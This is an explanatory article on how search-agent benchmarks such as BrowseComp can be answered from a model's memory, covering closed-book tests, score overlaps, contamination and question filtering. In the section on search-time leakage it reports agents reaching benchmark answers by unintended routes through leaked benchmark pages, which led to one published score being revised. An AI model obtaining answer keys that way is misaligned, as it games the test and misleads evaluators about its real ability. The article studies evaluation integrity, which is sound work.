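# Parametric-knowledge shortcuts in static browsing benchmarks: when models answer multi-hop questions without searching

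## How browsing benchmarks are built and how memory can answer them

A browsing benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well an AI system finds information on the web. The systems tested are search agents, large language models that can query a search engine and open web pages repeatedly before they answer. The questions ask for facts that people find hard to locate, so researchers tend to read a high score as evidence that an agent searches well.

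A language model trained on an enormous amount of web text can produce many facts from its weights without looking anything up. These facts are its parametric knowledge. If a question concerns a fixed historical fact, an agent earns the same point whether it finds the answer online or already knew it. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *REDSearcher*, a paper on building search agents, that final accuracy can therefore conflate direct recall with evidence gathered using tools.

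### Search agents and multi-hop questions

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a cycle that repeats until the model gives a final answer. In each round, the model reasons over the text collected so far, takes an action such as sending a query, and receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returns. The main tools are a search tool, which returns ranked links with short snippets, and a visit tool, which opens a page and extracts the relevant text. In the experiments of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents really search, each query returned up to ten results and an agent could take up to 250 steps on a question. The model does not have to start its reasoning from the observations. Its weights also store facts, so it can produce a candidate answer before the first search.

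Most browsing benchmarks use multi-hop questions, whose intended solution links several facts, usually from different pages. Some are sequential, meaning the solver needs one finding to look for the next. Others are parallel, meaning the solver collects the people or things that satisfy each clue and looks for the one that satisfies them all. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean benchmark, uses "multi-hop" only for the sequential kind. Of its 300 hand-written questions, 160 are sequential and 140 are parallel.

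Multi-hop questions are older than search agents. In the paper on *BrowseComp-Plus*, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) note that HotpotQA, an earlier multi-hop benchmark, draws only on Wikipedia, which model training covers extensively. Newer benchmarks use the open web, where the facts needed for an answer are more scattered and a solver must decide what to search for.

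### Writing a question backwards from its answer

The best-known of the newer benchmarks is BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025. It has 1,266 English questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. The answers are short, so a grader only has to compare an agent's final answer with the answer key.

The question writers worked backwards, first picking a person, place or thing and then choosing a set of its properties that together identify it (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). The question lists the properties and asks for the name. According to the review of earlier benchmarks in *LakeQA* (2026), writers kept adding conditions until only one answer remained. They then checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that leading models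 of the time failed on the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

BrowseComp questions are long and dense. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they average about 129 tokens (words or pieces of words). It also represents each question as a graph of the entities and attributes that lead to the answer, with about nine nodes on average. Questions in DeepSearchQA, another benchmark for search agents, average about 65 tokens and six nodes.

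Working backwards from an answer makes a question hard to solve and easy to check. A solver faces a huge number of possible starting points, while someone who already has the answer can look it up and compare it with the clues. Benchmark builders want this asymmetry because it makes grading quick and disputes rare. They also want stable answers. Lee and colleagues, for example, told their writers to use only answers that do not change over time. A fixed set of questions about unchanging facts is a static browsing benchmark, and one answer key can score every model. But because the facts do not change, they can also accumulate in training data for years.

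### Hard to find and easy to recall

BrowseComp's checks measured how hard an answer was to reach by searching and whether the models of early 2025 could supply it, but not whether the fact was missing from the web text that later models would learn from. A fact on an ordinary page can still be hard to find, because a search engine matches the words of a query to the words of a page and the question doesn't contain the words that would match. But a model can be trained on that page even if no one could find it by searching.

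This invented question has five clues. *Which botanical illustrator was born in a harbour town that lost its lighthouse to fire in the 1870s, trained under a teacher who had earlier designed postage stamps, published a single book, on mountain mosses, married a ship's doctor who later joined a polar expedition, and has a street in a city the illustrator never visited?* The answer is Ilse Varnholt. Everyone in the example is fictional.

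| Clue | Search route | Recall route |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour town with a lighthouse fire | Search for lighthouse fires; a page on coastal history gives three possible towns | Plays no part |
| Teacher who designed stamps | Search stamp catalogues; find Pavel Dront, then a school archive with eleven pupils, four of them from the three towns | Plays no part |
| One book, on mountain mosses | Look up the four pupils in a library catalogue; two wrote about mosses | Brings up the name Ilse Varnholt |
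| Marriage to a polar expedition's doctor | Open the crew list, find Emil Haske, then a biography that names his wife | Agrees with what the model holds about Varnholt |
| Street in an unvisited city | Open the city's street register to confirm | Plays no part |
| Outcome | Correct answer after a dozen or more searches and page visits | Correct answer after none |

The search route goes through a town, a teacher and a doctor, and a mistake about any of them can lead to a dead end. A model answering from memory doesn't have to identify each of these separately. It only needs to recall one name that fits a couple of distinctive clues. The question writer added the other clues to make the answer unique and the search difficult, but any of them could also have prompted the model to recall the name. Recall is less reliable, though. If a second illustrator wrote a moss book and married a doctor,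 the model may give the wrong name, whereas a careful searcher would notice that the birthplace does not fit. The grader compares only the final answer with the key, so it does not check how the model reached that answer.

*LiveBrowseComp* encourages this approach in its instructions for tests without tools: "Once you have a candidate that fits most clues, commit to it."

When tools are available, an agent can use both memory and search. It might recall Varnholt's name, search for it, open one biography and answer. Its log would then contain a query and a page visit, although the search only confirmed a guess. *LiveBrowseComp* uses the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for this habit of guessing from memory and searching mainly to confirm the guess. The habit works well on questions whose answers are easy to check, since one page may be enough.

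Some hops can be skipped because the question is flawed. *LakeQA* warns its annotators about clues that make an earlier step unnecessary. Its example question asks for the first lady who is married to the US president born in Hawaii and who is African American. The intended route identifies the president first, but "first lady" and "African American" are enough to identify her. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang and colleagues search for such bypasses automatically by checking the question's graph for a shorter path to the answer. This check cannot detect a shortcut that comes from a model's memory. Even if the graph for the Varnholt question had no shorter path, a model could still answer it from two clues.

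Models can fail to recall a fact even when they can reproduce it in its original context. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether each model could reproduce a fact when shown the text that originally surrounded it, then asked about the same fact in different wordings and in both directions. Frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could reproduce 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Rare facts and reverse questions were the hardest. A model may be able to name the club where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band when given the club. Most BrowseComp questions run in this harder direction, from properties to a name.

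Two further results from Calderon and colleagues suggest how models get around this difficulty. When models only had to recognise the answer in a multiple-choice list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Reasoning before answering also recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. So a model that reasons at length may be able to propose several names and test each against the clues, which turns a reverse question into a series of direct ones. This is an inference from their results, and they did not test it on browsing questions. Their percentages also describe facts from Wikipedia, while many BrowseComp clues probably come from less familiar pages.

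### Questions that give the path and questions that describe the target

A question's wording partly determines how likely a model is to answer it from memory. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), which introduces the WebDetective benchmark, distinguishes two kinds of help that a question can give and illustrates them with the family of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes.

A path-hinting question gives the steps and their order, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" The solver only has to find the brother, then the stepmother, then her husband. The paper puts HotpotQA in this group.

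A specification-hinting question lists attributes of the target instead. The WebDetective version asks for a presenter at the radio station 5AA who used to play football and is at least 20 years older than his wife, who was a Labor candidate in 2007. It has the same answer but mentions neither Kane Cornes nor the chain of relatives. The paper puts BrowseComp in this category and compares the attributes to a fingerprint. It criticizes these questions because the solver filters candidates against a list and never has to discover which connections matter.

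Short biographies usually mention a person's job, sporting career and marriage, often within a few sentences of the name, so a model that has learned from a few of them has seen the clues and the answer together. A model without tools can therefore identify Kane Cornes's father directly from the attribute list, whereas with the path-hinting version it must either recall each relative in turn or recognise that the chain leads to him.

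WebDetective's own questions are hint-free, as in "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" This wording removes both kinds of help, but a model may well remember a plain fact about a footballer's family. The WebDetective team therefore dropped any question that a strong language model could answer without documents. BrowseComp's writers ran a similar check on their own questions, but it protects the benchmark only for a limited time.

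### Why a fixed set of questions gets easier

BrowseComp's writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve their questions. This check excluded questions that those systems could answer in early 2025, but it could not exclude questions whose answers later models would learn.

There is good evidence that larger models recall more facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares 31 models on factual questions without giving them supporting text. Accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion in the Pythia family, and from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion in the Qwen3 family.

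The gains also reach facts that few pages mention. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tests recall of scholarly references and fits the results with an S-shaped curve:

recall ≈ σ(a·log N + b·log f + c)

Here N is the number of parameters, f is how often the topic appears in the training data, a, b and c are constants fitted to the results, and σ is the function that shapes the curve. At the low end of the curve, models invent plausible answers. In the middle, recall climbs steadily, and at the top it levels off. A static benchmark keeps f roughly constant, so as N grows, a question at the bottom of the curve for one model moves onto the slope for a larger one. The fit is loose (R² = 0.599 across 16 models), so the curve describes a tendency and will not predict whether a model can answer a given question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar pattern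 for rare facts, but also evidence that models lose some facts during the later stages of training, so a newer model does not automatically recall everything its predecessor did.

Training data also grows. Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. BrowseComp's writers used facts available in early 2025, so the training data of a model with a later cutoff can include both those facts and pages written about them since. *LiveBrowseComp* describes a gradual collapse in difficulty as models absorb the knowledge that the fixed questions require.

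When BrowseComp appeared, most of the systems its creators tested scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50%. By mid-2026, Lee and colleagues were citing reported scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Better searching surely explains part of the rise. But the *LiveBrowseComp* researchers found that one model could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without tools when it had four attempts at each, so we can't tell from the scores alone how large that part is.

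### Three ways to score without searching well

A benchmark score can rise in three ways without any gain in search skill, and what the builders can do about it depends on the cause.

A model with broad knowledge can work out the answer to a question using facts it learned from ordinary pages, such as biographies and local histories, even if the question never appeared in its training data.

Test-set contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then repeat an answer even if it has learned none of the facts the clues describe.

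Search-time leakage happens when an agent's search during the test turns up a page with benchmark material that reveals the answer. The agent can then copy the answer even if the model's weights hold nothing about the question.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the last of these problems under that name. Wang and colleagues grade it by severity. In the mildest cases, the search returns only links to a benchmark. In more serious cases, it returns the question's wording or source text without the answer, and in the worst cases it returns the question and answer together.

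Even a small leak can change a published BrowseComp score. In a revised report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found that the agent had reached three more of its 1,266 answers in unintended ways.

### Measuring what a model can answer alone

The simplest way to check whether a model can answer a benchmark's questions from memory is a closed-book test, in which the model answers them without any search or browsing tools. This rules out search-time leakage, but broad knowledge and test-set contamination can both still affect the score, and the test does not separate them.

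Models often give different answers to the same question, so researchers ask each question several times. *LiveBrowseComp* uses four independent attempts per question and two scores. Pass@4 is the share of questions the model answers correctly at least once, and Avg@4 is its average accuracy over all four attempts.

Suppose a model attempts each of a benchmark's 100 questions four times. It answers 10 questions correctly every time, 20 exactly once, and 70 never. Its pass@4 is 30%, because it answered 30 questions correctly at least once. Its avg@4 is 15%, because 60 of its 400 answers were correct. Pass@4 shows how many questions a model can answer from its own knowledge when it has several attempts, but it also gives full credit for one lucky guess. Avg@4 is closer to the accuracy a user would get from asking each question once.

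The tool gain is the score with tools minus the closed-book score. If the same model reaches a pass@4 of 75% on these 100 questions with tools, compared with 30% closed-book, its tool gain is 45 percentage points. Both scores must use the same model, questions and counting method. Subtracting the closed-book avg@4 of 15% from the 75% would suggest a gain of 60 points, 15 of which would come from the change in counting method.

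## Tests with the search tools taken away

If a model answers a browsing question correctly with no tools, the answer must have come from its weights. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) applies this closed-book test to six recent models. The researchers asked each model the questions from four existing benchmarks, four times each, and compared the results with those of the same models using search.

### Closed-book scores on four benchmarks

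The four benchmarks are BrowseComp; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of hard academic questions from domain experts. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, closed-book pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with a mean of 38.9%.

MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, at 44.5%. Among other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH and Seed 2.0 reached 50.2% on HLE.

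The HLE result is weak evidence of a shortcut. HLE tests expert knowledge and reasoning, and developers routinely report scores on it without tools, so a model that answers half of it unaided is using the abilities it is meant to test. Because the 38.9% mean includes HLE, it is a poor summary of how much of a browsing benchmark models can answer from memory.

The same paper's closed-book scores on BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp, are a better guide. Six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions in four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 was an outlier, again scoring 44.5%, while the other five scored between 19.7% and 25.5%. A closed-book test cannot show whether MiniMax's score reflects broad knowledge or leaked answers.

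Search raised the scores by very different amounts. On BrowseComp, it raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. The two models finished about three points apart, although MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly without search. The gains on HLE were small, at 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6.

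*LiveBrowseComp* treats this mismatch as a sign that final scores mix two abilities, knowing plausible answers and finding answers. That seems right, but some of the difference in gains arises because a model that starts higher has less room to improve. MiniMax started at 44.5% and could gain at most 55.5 points, while DeepSeek started at 20.4% and could gain up to 79.6. MiniMax gained 51% of the points available to it and DeepSeek gained 62%, so DeepSeek still improved more, but by a smaller margin than in raw points.

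### How many questions a model solves both ways

MiniMax scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them. Of the questions it solved with tools, it therefore also solved between 24% and 61% without them. Memory could account for 61% of its success with tools only if MiniMax with tools solved every question it had solved without them, and the two scores alone do not show that.

For every 1,000 questions, MiniMax solves 445 closed-book and 730 with tools. Those add up to 1,175, so it must solve at least 175 questions both ways, and the overlap could be as high as 445. Between 24% and 61% of the questions it solves with tools are therefore ones it also solves closed-book.

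In general, if C is the closed-book percentage and T the percentage with tools, the percentage solved both ways lies between these limits:

max(0, C + T − 100) ≤ solved both ways ≤ min(C, T)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores without tools (C) and with tools (T) add up to 90.2, which is less than 100, so there may be no questions that it answered correctly both ways. At most, such questions make up 20.4% of the benchmark, or 29% of those it answered correctly with tools.

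| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book pass@4 | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| Pass@4 with tools | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Tool gain | 28.5 points | 49.4 points |
| Questions solved both ways | 17.5–44.5% | 0–20.4% |
| Share of tool-aided successes also solved closed-book | 24–61% | 0–29% |
| Questions solved only with tools | 28.5–55.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

The tool gain is easy to misread because it is a net figure, the share of questions a model solves only with tools minus the share it solves only without them. In the last row, MiniMax's gain of 28.5 points could mean that search added correct answers on 28.5% of the questions and lost none, or that it added them on 55.5% and lost them on 27.0%.

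The true overlap is probably in the upper part of each range, because success with tools and success without them are likely to go together. A fact that many pages mention is easier both to remember and to find, and an agent with tools can still answer from memory. If the two were independent, MiniMax would solve 44.5% of its tool-aided successes closed-book, the same share as for all questions. The main reason to doubt that they go together is that search results can draw a model away from a correct answer.

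The researchers ran the same benchmark with and without search tools, so one could determine the figure by counting how many questions each model solved both ways, only with tools, only without tools, or not at all. These counts cannot be worked out from benchmark scores alone.

### How the settings affect the score

Three choices in *LiveBrowseComp*'s method affect the closed-book percentages, and they do not all push in the same direction.

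Pass@4 makes the scores look high because it counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. MiniMax's closed-book pass@4 of 44.5% could correspond to an average accuracy (avg@4) anywhere from 11.1%, if it got each solved question right exactly once, to 44.5%, if it got them right every time. With tools, its answers were fairly consistent, with a pass@4 of 73.0% and an avg@4 of 60.4%. Its closed-book answers may well be less consistent, since it has no way to check a guess. If every question had the same chance of success on every attempt, a 13.7% chance would be enough to produce the closed-book pass@4.

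Guessing will rarely produce the right person, book or institution, so even one correct answer in four suggests that the model has stored relevant information, though not that a user could rely on the answer.

The prompt also favours high scores. Its instructions were to commit to a candidate that fits most of the clues and to make a "best educated guess" when uncertain, and wrong answers carried no penalty. Models differ in how readily they guess, which can change their scores even when their knowledge is the same. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on closed-book factual questions. The newer model gave more correct answers, so a test that counts only those would have ranked it higher, but it also gave more incorrect answers, and its net accuracy was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

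Encouraging guesses is a reasonable way to measure how many answers a model could produce without searching. It is less suitable for predicting an agent's behavior in ordinary use, where it may search rather than rely on the same guess.

The third choice, how much the models could reason, probably lowered some scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 each answered in a single call. The researchers switched off DeepSeek's thinking mode but did not control MiniMax's thinking. The Kimi and GLM models reasoned first, and if they ran out of space before answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short and had the model continue to a final answer. Seed 2.0 ran at high reasoning effort.

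These differences matter because, as Calderon and colleagues found, reasoning before answering helps models recall stored facts. DeepSeek's 20.4% may therefore understate what it could recall, and the 24-point gap between it and MiniMax does not solely measure a difference in stored knowledge. If DeepSeek could reason during its runs with tools, some of its 49.4-point gain came from reasoning rather than searching, and its maximum overlap of 29% would be too low.

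*LiveBrowseComp* calls its closed-book scores a "conservative proxy" for what models know. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but harder to defend for a model that reasoned freely and had four chances to guess.

### Why a closed-book success does not show what the agent did

Even a perfect closed-book test would measure only what a model can do without tools, which may differ from what it does with them. Suppose a model remembers the name of Ilse Varnholt, the fictional illustrator from the earlier example. With a search engine, it might still start with the lighthouse fire, work through the towns, the teacher and the pupils, and reach her name entirely through evidence, without relying on what it remembered.

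A closed-book test can also understate how much a model relies on memory. A model might fail the test but still have learned in training that Pavel Dront designed postage stamps and later taught at an art school. With tools, it could go straight to the school's archive and skip the first half of the search. Anyone comparing its scores with and without tools would credit search with the whole success, although memory supplied one of the hardest steps.

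The overlap between the two tests is the number of questions for which memory alone would have been enough. It is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much an agent benefits from memory. Finding out whether an agent used its memory requires other evidence, such as the queries it sent or its behaviour when the supporting documents are missing.

### How the scores compare with those of 2025

*BrowseMaster* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a browsing agent, provides some older scores for comparison. Its results table lists five plain models separately from the agents that browse, which suggests that the plain models were tested without tools, though the paper does not explicitly label them that way.

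| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 27.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.9% | 29.1% |

These figures appear to be ordinary accuracies, while the newer closed-book scores of 20–45% on BrowseComp are based on the best of four attempts. The large increase within a year may partly reflect this difference in scoring.

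The limits on avg@4 allow a rough comparison with o1. MiniMax M2.5's average accuracy on BrowseComp must be at least 11.1%, compared with o1's 9.9%, so some increase is likely even at that minimum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average could be as low as 5.1%, so it could be above or below o1's. The same is true of Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, where its 62.0% means its average could be as low as 15.5%, compared with o1's 29.1%.

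The older table also shows that BrowseComp-ZH has always been easier to answer from memory than the English version. All five models scored higher on it, and DeepSeek-R1 scored more than ten times as high. Kimi's 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH is therefore partly due to the benchmark itself and should not be used to estimate how well models can answer BrowseComp from memory.

### Closed-book answers on older question sets

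Researchers have found similar results on question sets that predate search agents. *LiveSearchBench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark built from changes to the Wikidata database, begins by analyzing six of these sets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA consist mainly of questions about a single fact, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle have questions that require several steps.

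For models of several sizes, the researchers compared repeated attempts without search to one attempt with search:

Δₖ = pass@k without search − pass@1 with search

A positive Δₖ means the model is more likely to answer correctly at least once in k attempts without search than in one attempt with search. On the single-fact sets, the scores without search quickly caught up as k increased. On the multi-step sets, Δₖ was mostly positive at larger values of k. The paper concludes that static question sets can overstate the role of retrieval, and that search results sometimes introduce distracting or outdated material.

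The comparison favours memory because only the condition without search gets extra attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 50% chance with search. With one attempt each, search leads by 30 points. With four attempts from memory and one with search, memory leads by 59% to 50%. With four attempts each, search leads by 94% to 59%. The model's abilities are the same in all three cases, so a positive Δₖ does not by itself show that search did any harm.

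Allowing repeated attempts especially inflates scores when a question has few possible answers. Some multi-step questions are only about whether two things match, such as whether two rivers are in the same country. Four coin tosses would give the right yes-or-no answer at least once 94% of the time.

The analysis does show that the correct answer is often among those a model can produce. *LiveSearchBench* suggests that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training, could bring accuracy on one attempt closer to pass@k. If so, a high pass@k on a benchmark today is an early warning that closed-book scores on it may later be high.

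Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Think Big, Search Small*. They built a search system in which one model breaks a question into parts, other models search for each part, and a final model writes the answer from their reports. To study the first two roles, they needed a final model that would rely on the reports, so they tested two candidates without any retrieved text. The 3,869 test questions came from PopQA, a set of single-fact questions, and four sets of multi-step questions. They scored answers by exact match, which counts an answer only if its wording matches the key.

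Without search tools, DeepSeek scored 36.65% and Qwen3-32B scored 18.58%. Cai and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B because, with DeepSeek, they could not have told whether better searching had improved an answer or the model had already learned it in training.

The paper's results with search support its point more strongly than its own argument does. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, working as a single agent with a search tool over Wikipedia, scored 37.24% on the same questions. The paper does not specify which DeepSeek model took the test without retrieval, but if it was also V4-Flash, search added only 0.6 points. Qwen3-32B gained 12.8 points from search, rising to 31.38%. Exact match may hide part of the benefit, since it gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. A grader that judged meaning gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 57.89% with search, but there is no comparable score without search.

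Qwen3-32B is the safer choice, but it still scored 18.58% without the reports. The best version of the full system scored 42.54%, so up to 44% of its correct answers could be ones that Qwen3-32B would have produced without the reports.

### Filtering new questions

Benchmark builders can use the closed-book test before publication to remove questions that models can already answer. They draft a question, put it to one or more strong models without tools, and discard it if a model gets it right. BrowseComp and WebDetective both used checks of this kind. How well the filter works depends on which models the builders use, how many attempts they allow and how much the models can reason.

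Even a careful filter misses some questions that a model can answer without searching. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it will fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, so a filter based on four attempts will usually keep the question. If a benchmark has many such questions, the same model will score above zero when the builders test it again without search tools.

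A filter also works better against the model used to run it than against others. If two models can each answer 30 of 100 draft questions from memory, with 10 in common, filtering with the first model leaves 70 questions. The first model can answer none of these from memory, but the second can answer 20, or 29%, which gives it an advantage unrelated to search. Filtering with several models from different developers reduces this problem.

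Some filters use an agent's behaviour instead of its answers. Cai and colleagues started with 4,125 questions and removed the 256 (6%) that their main agent answered without sending a search request. Of these, 182 came from PopQA and only 9 from 2WikiMultihopQA. DeepSeek could still answer 36.65% of the remaining questions when it had no retrieval. Agents often search for things they could have answered from memory, so this kind of filter misses most of the questions they could answer without searching.

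All of these filters become outdated, because the questions stay the same while new models learn more. BrowseComp's questions passed their check in early 2025. About a year later, every model tested in *LiveBrowseComp* could answer at least a fifth of them in four closed-book attempts.

Benchmark builders can respond by repeating the tool-free test on new models or by replacing questions. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a benchmark of 300 questions that combine text and images, includes a tool-free test in its standard evaluation, giving models only the question and its images. Questions can still become answerable from memory, but the test shows how far this has happened for each new model. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang and colleagues describe an automated system that can retire overexposed questions and write new ones from recent facts. Models score poorly on the new questions without tools. The drawback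 is that scores from different editions are no longer based on the same questions.

Researchers could also keep a static benchmark and report scores only on the questions that a model fails without tools. That would remove the most obvious cases of recall, but each model would have its own set of questions, and a model with broad knowledge would face a harder set than one with little. A fairer version would remove every question that any of the compared models can answer without tools, though fewer questions would be left as the models improve.

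### Current scores and the missing baseline

By autumn 2026, the leading BrowseComp scores were above 90%. Most of the figures below come from Steel.dev, which tracks developer-reported scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement is the original source for that model's score. The multi-agent score for Claude Mythos 5 comes from a comparison by R&D World (2026), and the Kimi K3.1 Pro score comes from Moonshot AI's launch table, as LLM Reference records it.

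| System | BrowseComp | Set-up | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3% | Several agents | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | Four parallel agents | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | Up to 500 steps | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | Single agent | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | Single agent, up to 10 million tokens | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | Single agent | July 2026 |
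| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | Single agent, up to 10 million tokens | June 2026 |
| AREX-2 | 84.0% | Up to 1,500 turns | September 2026 |

The set-up around a model has a large effect on its score. Running several agents instead of one raised Claude Mythos 5's score by 5.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 83.4% in its developer's own test, at maximum reasoning effort, but averaged only 61.4% in *LiveBrowseComp*'s shared set-up. That set-up did not summarize or clear earlier material when the model's context filled up. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9% in its developer's test and 67.0% in the shared set-up, while Seed 2.0 scored 77.3% in both. The gain from adding tools therefore depends on both the model and its set-up. DeepSeek's 49.4-point gain could have been considerably larger with its developer's tools and settings.

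Closed-book results show that models can answer some questions from memory, but AREX-2, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, suggests that a model can also score well without knowing as much. It scored almost as high as GPT-5.5, at 84.4%, with only 27 billion parameters. That is far fewer than the largest models have, and smaller models generally recall fewer facts. Long, persistent searching probably made up for its limited knowledge. A closed-book score would test this, because its developers also gave it extra training that might have taught it some of the relevant facts.

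Such baselines are missing for the leading models too. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has a single BrowseComp row, with no score without tools. R&D World's comparison, which draws on launch documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, lists HLE scores with and without tools, but BrowseComp scores only with tools. The leading entries on Steel.dev describe tools, budgets and reasoning effort but give no closed-book score. Anthropic tests its models on closed-book factual questions, but those results cannot be subtracted from a BrowseComp score because the questions are different.

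On HLE, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, a gain of 5.5 points. GPT-5.5 gained 10.8 points, from 41.4% to 52.2%. Most of each HLE score therefore does not depend on tools. The same developers' tables do not allow this calculation for BrowseComp, although that benchmark is meant to test browsing. The closed-book BrowseComp scores for 2026 come from *LiveBrowseComp*, whose closed-book study included none of the systems in the table above.

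### Rationing searches instead of removing them

Another approach keeps the search tool but limits how often an agent can use it. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, does this for its *BrowseComp* leaderboard, running the same model with a maximum of 1, 5 or 25 search turns. A turn can include more than one query. The models see only excerpts from the search results and cannot open full pages or run code.

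| Model | Search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Perplexity | 33.7% | 57.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Parallel | 20.0% | 35.2% | 69.1% |

These results are good evidence that search matters. Claude Opus 5 scored 53.2 points higher with 25 turns than with 1, using the same weights and search engine. If it had been answering almost everything from memory, the extra turns would have made little difference. The choice of search engine also matters. With 25 turns, Opus 5 scored 89.0% with Perplexity and 82.2% with Exa. The number of questions differs between runs, from about 100 to more than 1,200, so small gaps mean little.

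The number of turns allowed also changes the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by 10.5 points with one turn and trailed it by 6.6 points with 25. Sol may have led with one turn because it knows more of the answers, makes better use of a single search, or is more willing to answer on little evidence, but the scores don't show which.

A one-turn score is not a substitute for a closed-book score. It can be higher because one good search may solve a question, or lower because a model may use its only turn to search and then fail to answer. OpenRouter gives an example of the second case with a sample question that OpenAI published, which describes a humorous comic character who breaks the fourth wall. The answer is Plastic Man. In the small-budget run, the model made two broad searches, found many candidates and stopped without a final answer, so it scored zero. With a closed-book prompt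 that required a guess, the model might have produced the name.

The gains from extra turns are also ambiguous, because the score would rise with the budget whether an agent used its 25 turns to follow evidence from page to page or to check remembered candidates until one fit. OpenRouter states that its grading is hard to shortcut through memorization because it depends on live, multi-step search. But the grader compares only the final answer with the reference, and *LiveBrowseComp*'s results show that some models can supply many of those answers without searching.

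OpenRouter's tests include no condition with zero turns. Adding one, with the same answer format and reasoning effort and a required final answer, would show how much of the one-turn score does not depend on search. Publishing the results for each question would also show which questions answered correctly at 25 turns were also answered correctly at zero.

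## Telling general knowledge apart from leaked answers

Broad knowledge and test-set contamination can both produce a correct closed-book answer, and they need different remedies. If answers have leaked, builders can repair the benchmark by writing new questions about equally old facts, but a model with broad knowledge will answer many of those questions too.

*LiveBrowseComp* says the effect it found is "not merely data contamination", because a model with broad knowledge can answer even questions that never leaked. It also says, correctly, that conventional contamination checks cannot detect the effect. But its closed-book scores don't show how much of the effect comes from broad knowledge and how much from leaked answers.

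### What the usual checks look for

The oldest check is n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A developer lists every run of, say, 13 words in the benchmark, searches the training data for matches and discards the documents that contain them. This finds copied questions but misses paraphrases and translations, and only someone who has the training data can do it.

Membership inference needs the model instead of the data. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it trained on. For a text x of n words, a tester can compute the average log-probability:

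score(x) = (1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

If a text scores well above similar text the model cannot have seen, the tester concludes that the text was probably in the training data. But predictable prose also scores high, and a text that appeared only once in the training data may score little higher than unseen text. Many providers of commercial models do not release the probabilities used to compute the score.

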